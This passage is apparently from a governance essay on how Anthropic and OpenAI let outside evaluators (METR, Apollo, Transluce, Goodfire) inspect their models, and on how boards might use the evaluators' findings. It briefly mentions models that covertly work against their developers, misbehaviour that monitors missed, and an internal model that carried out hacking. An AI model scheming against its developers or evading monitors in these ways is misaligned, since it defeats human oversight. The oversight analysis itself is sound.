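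This is clear evidence that evaluators with inside access can correct a company's published account. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic's directors knew, because METR's complaint, as reported, concerns the public version of the Risk Report. The directors are supposed to receive the report along with employees' criticism of it. If the private version gave the right impression, they were better informed than people who read only the public one.

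### METR's desks at Anthropic

Anthropic describes that project as separate from its embedded evaluator programme, which began with a promise by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk to staff, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic added that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

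In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

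METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are better than those for METR's test at OpenAI, where readers of the summary could not tell what had been removed.

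Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only group in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators must be independent, which means they cannot hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR, which is funded by donations, comes close to this standard. Accenture, a consulting firm that is also becoming an evaluator, is a harder case because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. With that much at stake in the relationship, Accenture has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit does.

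### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them. Transluce is a nonprofit that develops tools for examining models' behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | Task | Staff and time | Who gets the findings |
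|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors missed | Not clear | The public |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | The public, with the full version going to the SSC |
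| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and fix faults | Not clear | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI offers the evaluators some of what its own researchers use, including source code, training data and early versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Access differs by group. Apollo can see the results of training runs, including models' reasoning where it is available, and can send its own requests to partly trained models. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

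Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of working conditions. OpenAI has to approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It provides devices, workspace and computing power but no payment. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

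Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Their agreement bars Transluce from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. The research model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face incident was used only internally.

The rules on talking to staff matter most for finding what reports leave out. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, and it must record formal conversations. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. Under these rules, a researcher who isn't authorised can't discuss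 a doubt in detail with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer said that staff had skipped a test, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records itself or ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI declined to give one, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and employees' mistakes, but Apollo depends on OpenAI for both the confirmation and the records.

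Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential to the deal that evaluators have the right to publicly describe limits on what they could see. This is probably their most valuable right, because readers who know what the evaluators could not see can discount their conclusions accordingly.

### Altman's pledge and the dispute with Apollo

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, but Transluce says it does not have comparable access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not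 give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, welcomed the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he thought it fell well short of the pledge, and noted that none of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see it as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and that nobody could tell him why.

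OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. A gradual start is reasonable for a company opening its most sensitive research to outsiders, but Altman's pledge did not mention one. Transluce has already agreed on plans for a broader assessment in early 2027.

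The dispute escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said Apollo would get the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had ever carried out, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and could ask for more. Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

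This may partly be a disagreement about timing, because OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages. If the access stays that narrow, it matters a great deal, because Apollo is supposed to find out, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and training data cannot settle that. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

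### How bank examiners report to a board

Anthropic compared METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks to catch risks before they harm the public. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve assign year-round teams to big banks. Examiners read internal risk reports, check samples of loans against the original files, and question managers and internal auditors. The regulator chooses the examiners and has legal power to see the bank's records, so managers can't rule an awkward subject out of scope.

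Examiners send their written findings to the bank's directors as well as its managers, and they also meet the board. Regulators expect directors to read the findings and make sure managers fix the problems. The public sees very little of this because the bank generally may not disclose the findings. A bank director therefore receives a candid account of the company from people its managers did not choose.

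Outside evaluators at AI companies have less independence and authority than bank examiners. Anthropic picks its evaluators, decides what they may not see, and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. The evaluators can't order the company to fix anything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that big banks get rotating teams and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Unlike bank examiners, however, METR's evaluators can tell the public what they found.

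### Who hears from the evaluators

Transluce is the only one of the embedded groups known to have direct access to directors. It will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings, and can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. This is closer to how bank examiners report than anything else in either company's programme. This access matters most for internal models, because the committee should receive results that Transluce can't publish.

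The reported terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire at OpenAI include nothing similar, though the agreements themselves may. Apollo and METR write mainly for the public, and Goodfire mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Accounts of METR's arrangement at Anthropic also describe what it can publish but mention no right to report to the board, its safety and risk committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's directors can read the published reports, but they get the same redacted version as everyone else unless they ask for more.

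Both boards should question the evaluators directly, and either could invite them to a meeting without managers present. A company that lets METR talk to its engineers would struggle to explain why METR shouldn't talk to its directors. A standing rule would be better than an invitation, because directors are most likely to forget to invite an evaluator when managers' reports are reassuring.

The public reports can help directors even without a meeting. OpenAI's published principles for evaluators include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for security flaws, but during it managers know about findings that directors may not. A board could close that gap by requiring that it receive each report on the same day as management.

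### Whether directors can rely on evaluators

Six evaluators working full-time for four months put in about 4,000 hours, as much as 17 public-company directors together spend on all their board work in a year. Evaluators also know how to attack a monitoring system and have seen how other AI companies work, as METR has at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Directors could not replace them by visiting more often. Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts would probably also cover directors who rely on outside evaluators.

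The main danger is that directors will read a clean result too broadly. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious problem somewhere in a company's models, and an evaluator finds 90% of the problems in whatever it examines. If it can examine everything, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to about 2%. If it can examine only a quarter of the places where the problem might be, it will find fewer than a quarter of problems, and a clean report lowers the chance only to about 16%. An evaluator that found only half of the problems but could examine everything would lower it to about 11%. In this invented example, limiting the scope weakens a clean report more than a fairly large loss of skill would.

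Evaluators also have reasons to avoid conflict with a company. They need its permission to return, and METR's investigators admitted after the Hugging Face inquiry that worrying about this had affected some of their drafting. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them. METR and Transluce take no fee, but the companies still choose them. A board committee could instead choose the evaluators and negotiate their terms, as audit committees commonly do with financial auditors.

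Even an evaluator with complete access might not check whether managers tell the board what they learn. Directors could check this by comparing METR's 61-page report with whatever the SSC received about the exercise.

Directors also have powers that evaluators lack. If Apollo and OpenAI can't agree on which records Apollo may see, members of the SSC could use the OpenAI Foundation's right of access to request the records themselves, or press managers to give Apollo access. An employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list could also speak to a director without using the process OpenAI designed for evaluators, if the employee felt sure the company allowed it.
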